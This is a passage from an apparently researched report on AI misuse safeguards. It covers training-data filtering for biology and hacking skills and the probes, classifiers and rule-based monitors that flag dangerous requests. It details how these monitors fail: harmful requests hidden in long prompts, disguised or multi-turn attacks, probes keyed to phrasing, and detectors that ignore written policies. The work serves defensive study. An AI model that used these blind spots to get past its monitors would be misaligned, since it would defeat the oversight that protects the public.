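The researchers next wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the collection of biology papers used to define what the filter should remove. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered model did. In the terms used above, including the abstract set f to 1.

The researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract in hand, so the test mostly measures reading comprehension. It shows that the filtered models could still use a fact they had just seen. It doesn't show whether they could use fifty such facts to complete a long laboratory project, which a model of this size almost certainly couldn't do, filtered or not.

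Filtering also works less well against behaviour that needs no special facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model whose training text other researchers had filtered for toxic and harmful material. It resisted further training on harmful answers only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and it was more vulnerable to some prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents, and fails on what they call propensities, such as being abusive or going along with a harmful request. That fits the prediction, because a model trained without abusive forums still learns all the words needed for an insult from other text.

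### Leaving out the hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a similar comparison for hacking, using a model about 400 times as large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of its earlier Kimi K3 with far more training after pretraining, much of it practice on tasks from hundreds of fields. According to Maier's summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company found that the model's ability to attack software rose steadily as this later training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training text and to security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both for the public release and kept the general programming.

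The company's test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model receives the program's source code and a short hint, and has to produce a working attack. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The older K3 solved 33.3%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). K3's lower score is consistent with the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which British and American government testers found that it performed well below the leading models.

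The new training raised the score by 57 points without the cuts and by 48 with them, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the gain. That fraction understates their effect, because a score of 90% has little room left to rise. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. K3 had 0.5 successes per failure, the released model had 4.3, and the model trained without the cuts had 9.5. By this measure, the cuts removed more than half of the improvement, though the released model still did far better than K3.

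Moonshot also had the modest aim of not releasing a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as the company put it in a quote in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. A drop of 9.5 points may be enough for that, since by Moonshot's own figures it put the model behind DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scored 85.7%.

Most of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability seems to be built from common skills. To attack a program, you read unfamiliar code, guess where it might break, try something and learn from the error message. Programmers do all of this when they fix ordinary bugs, and Moonshot kept the bug-fixing training.

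But the later training may only have taught K3.1 Pro to use whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. K3.1 Pro started from K3, and the cuts probably didn't touch K3's original pretraining text. The cut and uncut versions would both have inherited that knowledge, so comparing them can't rule this explanation out. To do that, Moonshot would have had to filter the pretraining text and retrain a 3-trillion-parameter model from the beginning, which is a lot of work for a control experiment.

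### Why biology and hacking might differ

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Source | O'Brien and colleagues | Moonshot AI, Maier |
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | about 3 trillion |
| Stages filtered | all of training | later training only |
| Task | recall a fact | produce a working attack |
| Material supplied | none in the main test | source code and a hint |
| Score without the filter | 36.3% (guessing: 25%) | 90.5% |
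| Score with the filter | 24.4% | 81% |

The last two rows suggest that biology depends on facts and hacking on skills, which is partly true. General intelligence can't supply the name of the gene behind a particular trait. A flaw in a program is there in the source code for anyone patient enough to find it, and an attacker can check a guess in seconds. Living things don't come with such readable source code, and an experiment can take weeks, so biologists rely more on what other people have written down.

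However, the tests also differ in a way that would produce this result by itself. Moonshot's test gives the model the program and a hint, so the prompt contains the facts it most needs. That makes it comparable to the biology questions that came with an abstract, where filtering also made little difference. In both experiments, models did well after filtering when the prompt contained most of the specific information, so the findings agree more closely than the main scores do.

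We could check this by swapping the tests. We could give K3.1 Pro and its uncut version a closed-book quiz on the security material that Moonshot removed. If the uncut version did much better on the quiz, while the gap on practical tasks stayed small, the removed material had mainly taught facts that the practical tasks don't require. For biology, we would need to give a filtered model a harmless practical task, such as planning a routine experiment and correcting the plan when something goes wrong. The 6.9-billion-parameter models are too weak for this to be a very useful test.

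The same filter might remove much less capability from a large model than from a small one. A larger model has learned more about subjects closely related to the missing material, and it is better at inferring what was removed.

### Facts that no text states

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) gave an early demonstration of how a model might recover a fact censored from its training data, using hints scattered across many documents, none of which states the fact. In one task, the researchers trained a model on distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. Each distance places the unnamed city somewhere on a circle around a known city, so three distances are usually enough to locate it. After training, the model could name the city as Paris and use this to answer further questions, without any worked examples in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning.

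Other models learned from the results of individual flips that a coin was biased, or learned a function from input-output pairs well enough to define it and compute its inverse. This ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated structures.

This is a problem for filters, which work on one document at a time. A filter based on a list of technical terms would not flag a table of distances. But the task was easier for the model than it looks, because the model already knew about Paris and only had to connect a new label to that concept. Bias in a coin is also a familiar idea. Working out a method of attack that nobody has described would require the model to build a new concept instead of labeling an existing one.

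On the harder biology test, the scores of O'Brien and colleagues' models stayed close to what guessing would give, even though plenty of general biology must have passed the filter. That is some evidence that this kind of inference didn't help them much. We can't assume the same of models hundreds of times larger.

### What a capability depends on, and how the model represents it

Removal experiments measure a model's behaviour rather than the geometry of its representations, so they don't show whether a capability that disappears with the rare texts had a dedicated direction, or whether one that survives is built from common parts.

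News stories and thrillers about biological weapons seldom use two technical terms from virology, so many of them probably passed the filter used for the biology models. A model trained on them could have a clear direction for biological weapons as a topic but have learned almost none of the science. Its test scores would be the same without that direction.

K3.1 Pro could be a case of the reverse. If it learned to hack by combining ordinary programming skills, it may have combined them so often in practice tasks that a separate direction for "attacking this program" became more efficient, as with the danger of mixing cleaners. A monitor could then find a signal for the whole concept even though the capability came from common parts. The parts may instead simply be active together each time, and a score of 81% is compatible with either explanation.

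Developers who filter out dangerous texts could make their models harder to monitor. If a model's direction for a danger comes mostly from texts that describe the danger, deleting those texts could weaken the signal a probe would read, while leaving the model with enough common skills to do some of the harm. The 4chan experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues is weak evidence for this.

O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied how ignorance from filtering affects a model's internal representations, and they released their models partly so that others could. Their filtered and unfiltered models share the same design, which makes them close to ideal for this comparison. A researcher could delete the components' directions from both and test whether a new probe can still detect the weapon concept. If a strong signal remained only in the unfiltered model, the removed documents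 would be its likely source. If it remained in both, the models probably learned the concept from news and fiction, or the probe can read the combination by accident. The researcher would also need to check that both models represent the components equally well, because a filter that removes one document in twelve may have damaged those representations too.

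## What would a monitor aimed at the rare concept miss?

Removing dangerous texts from training may leave a model with enough skill to do harm, so developers also need to watch how people use it. The most direct way is to monitor for the rare concept itself, such as making a biological weapon.

A monitor aimed at the rare concept targets exactly what the developer cares about, and in principle it can avoid flagging vaccine research, hospital reports and other harmless biology. It can work even if the model has no dedicated direction for the concept, as long as its training examples include near misses. Using a more flexible probe doesn't remove the need for those examples. Schwarz also trained nonlinear probes, including small neural networks, on the usual broad examples. They blocked fewer legitimate requests than the simple probes, but at the thresholds carried over from training, they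 and an additional linear probe caught only 20–67% of harmful requests.

A monitor with a narrow target can work very well. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes BioSafe-Guard, a classifier that detects requests to design toxic proteins. After training on 300 requests for toxins and 300 for harmless proteins, it caught 624 of 631 requests about toxins it had not seen before (98.9%) and blocked 3 of 300 harmless requests. All seven misses involved proteins that a public database lists as toxins but that researchers routinely study for medicine, farming or biochemistry. None of the harmless requests involved toxins, so we don't know whether the guard would block someone who asks about a toxin in order to develop an antidote.

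### Learning from a handful of examples

A rare danger may offer too few examples to train a monitor. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes for spam and dishonesty trained on as few as one to ten positive examples. The spam probes used Gemma-2-9b's activations to identify spam in a collection of emails. For dishonesty, Llama-3.3-70B first answered a question correctly and then was pressured to give a false answer. For example, a prompt might say that the user's boss dates the Eiffel Tower to 1905 and that a helpful assistant must agree.

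The researchers compared training probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples with training them on the same positives and a larger set of negatives (1,750 for spam, 340 for dishonesty). They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared.

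Extra negatives probably help by ruling out accidental patterns. If a probe is trained on three spam emails and three ordinary ones, and all three ordinary ones happen to mention meetings, it may learn that emails that don't mention meetings are spam. It is much less likely to make that mistake with 1,750 ordinary emails. Developers who want to detect weapons plans also have plenty of ordinary conversations, but these rarely combine pathogens, production and concealment, so they won't stop a probe from classifying any conversation that does as a weapons plan. The developers still have to write near misses, which are harmless conversations that combine all three.

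The benefit did not clearly carry over to unfamiliar data. On spam text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 for email probes with one to ten positives but lowered recall by 3.1 points. With 50 to 150 positives, both measures fell slightly. A weapons monitor could face a similar change in data if its examples come from published reports and its users write casual questions.

Doubling the number of positive examples with spam written by another language model helped the probes about as much as doubling it with real examples. Adding ten or twenty times as many generated examples made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the generator's style.

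Tyagi and Heimersheim also kept only emails that the model itself could classify correctly, because they wanted to test the probe and not the model's ability to classify the emails. Their result shows that a few examples can be enough to find a concept the model has already learned, but a few may not be enough for a weapon that hardly ever appeared in the model's training data.

The number of examples a probe needs also depends on how varied the concept is. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) compared probes for several concepts on the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT. Cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by only a few hundredths for probes that detect harmful or high-stakes text, but by up to 0.21 for probes that detect instructions. The paper attributes the difference to how many kinds of case the examples must cover,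 not to how hard each kind is to detect.

A simple calculation shows why variety matters so much. Suppose a danger comes in k equally common kinds and the developer collects n examples at random. The average share of kinds with no example is

(1 − 1/k)ⁿ

If a concept comes in three kinds, ten examples miss about 2% of them on average. If it comes in 50, ten examples miss 82%, 80 examples miss 20%, and 590 miss almost none. A narrowly defined weapon may come in only a few kinds, which favours a narrow monitor. But "biological weapons" covers many agents, methods and stages of work, and a probe trained on ten examples of one method may learn little about the others.

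### A short request in a long prompt

Even a well-trained probe can miss a danger that takes up only a small part of the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cybersecurity experts labelled attacks and near misses, such as a request to explain how a famous past breach worked. The researchers trained the probes mostly on short prompts, because storing activations for very long ones takes enormous amounts of memory. They then tested the probes on long prompts, including some with a harmful request among large amounts of harmless code.

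| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short near misses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Attention probe, highest single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 17.4% |
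| Rolling-means probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14.1% |

The linear probe averages its score over every token. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 100-token request has only about 0.01% of the weight, so even an extremely high score there hardly changes the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the harmless tokens still outweighed the request.

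One remedy is to use the highest score in the text instead of the average. But this causes more false alarms on long texts, which have more chances to contain a high score by accident. If each of 900,000 tokens had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, 59% of harmless prompts of that length would trigger one. The probe that used the highest single-token scores missed none of the long attacks, but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

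For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise called a rolling-means probe. It computes a weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window, then takes the highest average. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 designs. Both approaches cut the share of missed long attacks to 3–5% without training on long prompts. Training on long prompts cut it to 1.3% but was 22 times as expensive. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

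These probes still missed about 9% of short, plain attacks, roughly the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when given the prompts directly. Most of the classifiers, including Gemini, missed a larger share of attacks that users disguised or spread over a conversation. Cyberattacks are an easier case than a rare weapon in one respect, because experts can collect and label far more examples of them.

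### A single alarming word

High scores on a few tokens are a particular problem in biology, where a vaccine researcher may name a dangerous pathogen in every sentence. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tried to make probes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rely less on single words.

Their probe scores each token and averages the scores over a window of the latest 16 tokens. In training, an exchange's score is the average of its eight highest window scores. If one window scores 8 and the others score 0, the exchange scores 1, whereas taking the maximum would give 8. Training also penalises uneven scores on harmless exchanges, which discourages sudden spikes. The researchers did not apply that penalty to harmful exchanges, where it suppressed real evidence.

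However, the windows overlap. A single token belongs to up to 16 of them, so one extreme token can raise all eight of the highest windows. Requiring several high windows therefore gives less protection against a single extreme token than it seems to, so the monitor also relies on the penalty on spikes.

At a 1% false positive rate, the new method improved recall by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes. On biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.982, compared with 0.974 for the probe it builds on. This difference is small, but AUROC mostly measures performance at false positive rates too high for practical use.

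The choice of harmless examples made a much larger difference. He and colleagues averaged recall over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving each tenfold range equal weight. When the harmless examples were everyday chats, the new probe scored 96% on this measure. It scored 68% on a separate set of biology conversations, only some of which broke the rules. Their version of Google's rolling-means probe fell from 93% to 20%. The harmful examples also differed between the two sets, so the harmless near misses may not explain the whole drop.

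A further test used 448 harmless prompts that contained alarming biological words in crossword clues, spelling corrections and similar settings. All the probes and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these than on the main biology tests. Most of the probes also flagged players who asked for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a video game about spreading a disease. Long expert discussions remained difficult too, because they can keep the score high throughout rather than at just one word.

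### A thousand false alarms for each danger

A 1% false positive rate is far too high if the danger is rare enough, and even 0.1% can be. Suppose one conversation in a million is dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of a billion conversations, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 dangerous ones but also flag about a million harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each dangerous conversation.

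If p is the share of dangerous conversations, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then

chance that an alarm is real = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

| False positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged per dangerous conversation | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 49% |

Raising recall from 95% to 100% would hardly change these numbers. To make about half the alarms real, the developer needs a false positive rate of one in a million. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n harmless conversations, we can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate of one in a million with that confidence, the developer would need about 3 million harmless conversations with no false alarms, whereas the keyword test used 448 prompts.

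To account for the rarity of attacks, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by weighting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and false alarms on near misses less than half as heavily as missed attacks. This is reasonable if near misses are a small share of traffic, but near misses can still produce many of the false alarms. Suppose one harmless conversation in 1,000 is a near miss, and the monitor flags 10% of near misses and 0.01% of everything else. Each group then produces about 100 false alarms per million conversations.

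The near misses come mostly from people with legitimate reasons to discuss dangerous biology, so a monitor that blocks whatever it flags will mainly obstruct researchers. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and the software around them on biosecurity tasks. The companies' filters blocked so many requests that the model itself could assess the request in only a fraction of the runs. The models also failed to recognise many of the concealed threats. A second, slower check on each flagged request could let some researchers through, but it can't catch dangers that the first monitor missed.

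### What are these detectors reading?

A monitor labelled "biological weapons" may respond to something else that its training examples had in common. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on public sets of harmful and harmless requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same sets, but often failed on requests from other sets. One probe on Gemma-3-27b recognised none of the harmful requests in an unfamiliar set. On the familiar sets, simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes.

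The researchers then rewrote the harmful requests to make them harmless while keeping their form, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of the rewritten requests as harmless. When the researchers paraphrased some of these to change the form too, accuracy rose to 83–100%. The probes had evidently learned how the harmful requests in their training sets were phrased.

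Alarming words also triggered false alarms in these probes, which flagged 40–80% of a set of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Schwarz's probes rarely flagged harmless prompts from the same collection, but they flagged most of the legitimate requests in matched pairs. A monitor can therefore pass a test for trigger words and still be unable to distinguish a harmful request from legitimate work on the same topic.

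A related problem arises when a monitor has to apply a written rule. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) tested detectors that check whether a situation complies with regulations. For example, the rule might require a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the case might describe a company that kept it for 400. The paper's probe had learned to recognise cases that sound like violations. Across 20 areas of regulation, its average AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule and 0.955 when it was retrained with the rule deleted, shuffled or replaced by one from another area. With the rule but no case, AUROC was 0.563, close to guessing.

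The researchers then built a test in which this shortcut fails. For example, one rule might require deleting data within 90 days, while another requires keeping it for at least 90 days. Keeping data for 400 days breaks only the first rule, and keeping it for 30 days breaks only the second. Predicting whether a rule was broken therefore requires knowing both the rule and the case. This is the same problem as Olah's black circles and white triangles, which no weighted sum of separate parts can solve.

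On 200 sets of two rules and two cases, existing fast detectors had AUROCs of 0.50–0.54. The best probe retrained on the new test reached 0.67. A language model scored 0.507 when it had to answer in a single token, and 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets when it could reason step by step first. So the sets contained the information needed to solve the test, but the fast detectors didn't combine it.

Even giving a detector the rule did not ensure that it used it. Latent Policy Guard, which is designed to apply whatever policy it receives, correctly identified the position of the relevant clause 91–95% of the time. But when the researchers replaced that clause with one permitting the same behaviour, the verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases.

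These experiments are about regulations, whereas a weapons monitor can often work with one fixed definition, so it matters less if the monitor ignores a written rule. This becomes a serious problem if a developer hopes to cover a newly discovered danger by adding a sentence to the monitor's policy. The developer would have to check that the new sentence changes the monitor's verdicts, and may need to train the monitor on new examples instead.

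### Dangers that nobody has labelled

Before developers can write those examples, someone has to recognise the danger. Official weapons lists and companies' safety policies can lag behind research, leaving a classification gap in which a danger exists but no category covers it. A recent example is mirror life, which is still theoretical and means organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. In December 2024, a group of scientists, most of whom had initially been sceptical, published a report warning that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic for people, animals and plants.

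Shortly before publication, one of them tested whether language models could help people see the danger (Esvelt, 2025, *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*). He asked twelve people with graduate training in biology to predict what would happen if someone released mirror bacteria. Ten used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two used web search alone. The average scores out of 100 were 28 with Claude and 43 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36. Claude often misled participants by telling them that the bacteria could not grow.

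Esvelt then questioned the same model himself, trying not to reveal anything that would earn marks. Its summary scored 80, while a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 5 under the same conditions. This was a small case study of one threat, and Esvelt may have guided the model more than he intended. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

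The result still illustrates how a monitor can fail. Claude presumably had features for bacteria, immunity and ecology, but its training text didn't contain the report's conclusions, so it had little chance to learn a direction for this danger. Whether it put the parts together depended on who was asking. When it told participants that the bacteria couldn't grow, even a perfect probe for the model's own recognition of danger would probably have detected nothing. A user who already understands the threat is more worrying, because they could lead the model to useful conclusions in a conversation that a monitor trained only on known weapons would classify as ordinary biology.

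A general probe for harmful requests might help if the user talked about hurting people, but it would have less to detect if the user asked only scientific questions, as Esvelt did. A monitor for common components might flag the subject matter without a name for the threat, though it would also flag many legitimate biologists.

Since the report's publication, developers have been able to write examples about mirror life and train a monitor on them. Esvelt suggests a way to start earlier for threats that only a few experts know about. Those experts would train "spotter" models to each recognise a specific secret threat. Other language models would explore many conversations with a new model, and the spotters would analyse the transcripts securely. If a spotter found its threat, the developer could add safeguards before or soon after release. The training examples would be sensitive, so the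 experts and the developer would have to keep them secret. No one could train a spotter for a threat that experts had not yet recognised.

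## What would a monitor aimed at common components miss?

A monitor can instead look for the common parts of a danger and raise an alarm when they occur together. The main advantage is that examples of the parts are plentiful. Nobody can collect 500 real conversations about an obscure weapon, but it is easy to find 500 texts each on pathogens, industrial production and hiding something from the authorities. Common concepts also tend to have cleaner directions than rare ones, so a detector for concealment should be more reliable than one trained on a handful of attack plans.

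The components are also reusable. A developer with good detectors for 20 components can cover a new danger by writing a rule that combines some of them. They could do this the day experts describe the danger, before anyone has written a training example. But this only works if the components are enough to identify the danger, and they can't distinguish the weapons plan from the secretive vaccine maker, which has the same ones.

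### From sentences to rules

In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this kind, modelled on the rules that cybersecurity teams write and share to detect attacks. Its 23 components, which they call cognitive elements, describe what a model is doing or discussing. They consist of seven instructions to the user (such as to send something), three tasks (such as creating content), six behaviours (such as making threats) and seven topics (such as taxation).

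For each element, the language model GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short texts. A text for "threaten" might warn the reader of consequences unless they pay. The researchers gave each text to the model they wanted to monitor and asked it to revise the text while thinking about the element, such as making threats. They recorded the model's activations on the tokens it wrote in reply. This produced better detectors than having the model only read the texts.

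The detector is a small neural network that processes these activations five tokens at a time and outputs 23 probabilities, one for each element. Several can be high at once. Each training text illustrated only one element, but the detector also worked on mixtures of elements. In 54% of the misuse dialogues it detected, some tokens had more than one element active. Running the detector added less than 1% to the model's time per token.

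In the last step, the system checks its rules against a list of the elements that have appeared anywhere in the conversation. Each rule combines elements with "and", "or" and "not". The rule for tax scams requires both "threaten" and "taxation". Suppose a scammer has a model pose as a tax official. When the model brings up an unpaid bill, the system adds "taxation" to the list. When the model warns the victim about arrest six messages later, the system adds "threaten" and the rule fires. The developer can have the system stop the model at that point or send a prepared reply.

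Other rules are longer. For a romance scam, the model must engage the user emotionally, either give one of the seven instructions or mention a means of payment, and either build trust or pose as a human. Fourteen of the 23 elements appear in more than one of the nine rules, so the parts can be reused, at least among these types of misuse.

### Nine types of misuse

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the rules on nine kinds of misuse: phishing, attacks on databases, encouraging delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, election propaganda, racism and three kinds of scam. For each, they had 150 misuse conversations, with 50 set aside for choosing thresholds, and 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. For racism, the harmless ones included questions about the history of particular ethnic groups. They also tested the rules on 1,000 ordinary conversations from two public collections, UltraChat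 and DialogSum.

The most useful comparison is with a classifier that the researchers trained on the same model's activations to recognise whole types of misuse. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of recall and the share of harmless conversations that the monitor does not flag.

| Measure | GAVEL | Whole-type classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, average of nine types | 0.96 | 0.92 |
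| Related harmless conversations flagged, average | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Related harmless conversations flagged, phishing | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Related harmless conversations flagged, elections | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary UltraChat conversations flagged | 0.088 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary DialogSum conversations flagged | 0.008 | 0.00 |

GAVEL did better on the related conversations, the harder test. But more than half of the classifier's average error comes from phishing, and the classifier was at a disadvantage because the researchers trained it on 9,000 misuse dialogues and list no harmless ones. Adding near misses to the training data greatly reduced this kind of error in Kale and Vishwanath's experiment on prompt injection, so a whole-concept monitor trained that way might have matched GAVEL.

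GAVEL's false positive rate also depends on details of the detector. In a separate comparison of ways to read the activations, the chosen method flagged 14% of harmless shopping conversations and 9% of harmless conversations related to racism.

The order reverses on ordinary conversations, where GAVEL flagged 8.8% of the UltraChat conversations, almost three times as many as the whole-type classifier. One reason may be that all nine rules run at once. If each rule flagged a different 1% of conversations, the nine would flag 9% in total. A shared library of 100 independent rules, each with the same 1% error rate, would flag 63%.

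Some of the rules are also very broad. The election rule needs only "create content" and "electoral politics", which would match a student's essay on voting reform. The phishing rule needs "create content" plus personal information or an instruction to click or provide something, which would match many newsletters. The researchers also had GPT-4 judge the conversations from their text. It flagged 30% of the harmless election conversations when given the definitions behind the rules, and none without them.

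GAVEL flagged only about 2% of the harmless election conversations, so its detectors probably apply the elements more narrowly than their names suggest. That helped here, but it weakens one of the main arguments for rules, which is that anyone can read a rule and know what the monitor will do.

GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, so the detectors may partly have learned how GPT-4.1 writes threats. The researchers also tested on three outside collections, using elements and rules that a language model generated from a description. Recall was 76% for phishing, compared with 95% on their own phishing conversations, and 91–98% for political content and two kinds of hate speech. However, they report only recall for these tests, so the results don't show how often the detectors flagged harmless text.

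None of the nine types is a rare catastrophic capability. Chatbots hardly ever threaten anyone in ordinary use, so "threaten" is probably the main component that lets the tax-scam rule distinguish scams from other conversations. A biological weapon has no component that is similarly rare, because biologists discuss pathogens and production every day.

The experiment doesn't strictly test detection of dangers that have no examples either, since the researchers used misuse conversations of every type to set the thresholds. They came closer with a later case, in which a model covertly promotes a medical service while appearing to give neutral advice. A new rule caught 73% of these conversations and flagged 1% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4 caught 24%. But only one of the rule's five elements, "build trust", was among the original 23, so the researchers had to build the other four.

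### Bioweapons classifiers from 2024

People chose GAVEL's components, but a developer could also take components from an SAE's dictionary. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, an informal 2024 note, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tried this for prompts related to biological weapons. They trained classifiers mostly on generated prompts and compared those that used SAE features with those that used the model's raw activations.

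Their most readable classifier was a small decision tree over three features, all about dangerous pathogens and their handling. The tree checks whether one feature fires, then checks one of the other two depending on the result, so each path is an "and" rule with two conditions. In a fuller comparison, trees that could check up to five features in a row were less accurate than logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of all the features. A likely reason is that a tree uses only a few strong features on any prompt and ignores the many weak ones.

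The features also exposed a flaw in the training data. One feature fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and headings, and counted strongly towards a prompt being classified as harmless. The feature was unrelated to danger, but such instructions were more common in the harmless generated prompts than in the harmful ones. When Bricken and colleagues removed the feature and retrained the classifier, its scores fell on most of the generated test sets and stayed the same on prompts written by people. The classifier based on raw activations had learned the same cue, but nobody could have identified it by inspecting that classifier's weights.

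More recent work suggests that such cues are common and hard to remove. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers for malicious prompts on 18 collections and checked which features stayed useful when one collection was left out of training. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% in one model and 44% in another depended heavily on a particular collection. Switching off all 14 such features in the first model changed AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried the same information. Deleting a misleading component from a monitor's list may therefore not solve the problem.

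Bricken and colleagues found a clearer advantage for features on unfamiliar kinds of text. Their feature-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations, on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted to other encodings. That fits the idea that common components are more stable than whatever else a classifier picks up. But the SAE's training mixture was 90% biology, and raw activations did slightly better in one of the two models on prompts written by people.

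The advantage hasn't held in every test. In Fomin's tests on collections missing from training, SAE features did worse than raw activations with Llama-3.1-8B (AUROC 0.838 against 0.912) but better with Gemma-3-27B (76% accuracy against 68%). Results also vary by language. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a detector that flags text as toxic if any of a few SAE features fires anywhere in it. In English, its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real, was above 0.90. The English features worked well in Russian and French but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. By contrast, GAVEL's recall stayed between 86% and 98% when its researchers tried four of the nine types in Spanish and Mandarin. One possible reason for the difference is that toxic language depends more on particular words than "taxation" does.

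In 2024, Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on only the part of the activations that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. It did about as well as the classifiers that used the features or the full activations. They suggest that the unreconstructed part still contains faint remnants of every feature, because SAE training makes features weaker than they should be. It could also contain information about dangerous biology that the SAE's dictionary of components lacks.

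### The arithmetic of "and"

An "and" rule fires only if all its detectors fire, so it misses whenever any one of them does. If k detectors each have recall r and miss independently, the rule's recall is rᵏ.

| Recall of each detector | Two detectors | Three detectors | Five detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |

A rule that requires all five of its 90% detectors to fire misses about two in five dangerous conversations if the detectors miss independently. But their misses may be related. If vague wording makes three 95% detectors fail on the same conversations, a rule requiring all three still catches 95%, compared with 85% if no two fail on the same one. Independent misses give about 86%, close to that worst case. With five 90% detectors the gap is larger, at 59% for independent misses and 50% in the worst case.

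In return, the rule handles near misses that lack one component much better than a probe that adds up the parts. At the noise level used earlier for such probes, a sum of three components misses 12% of dangerous texts and flags 12% of these near misses. Three separate detectors joined by "and" miss 7% and flag 2%, because a strict "and" doesn't let a very strong "pathogens" signal make up for missing concealment, as a sum does. GAVEL can also give each rule a graded score, the geometric mean of its elements' probabilities, which drops sharply when one element is very unlikely. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.20, compared with an ordinary average of 0.60.

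The false alarms depend on how often the parts occur together in harmless conversations. Suppose three components each appear in 5% of them. If they are independent, all three coincide in

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 0.0125% of harmless conversations, which is 125 in a million. But components of a real danger are rarely independent. If each further component appears half the time once the first is present, as it might among working biologists, the figure is

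0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125

or 1.25%, which is 12,500 in a million. That is 100 times as many, even though each component is exactly as common as before. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, the rule would raise more than 14,000 false alarms for each danger it catches.

These false alarms would also fall mostly on a small group of people. Suppose 2% of harmless conversations come from biologists, and each component appears independently in 80% of those conversations and about 3.5% of the rest, which keeps each component's overall rate at about 5%. In a million harmless conversations, the rule would flag about 10,240 from biologists and about 40 from everyone else.

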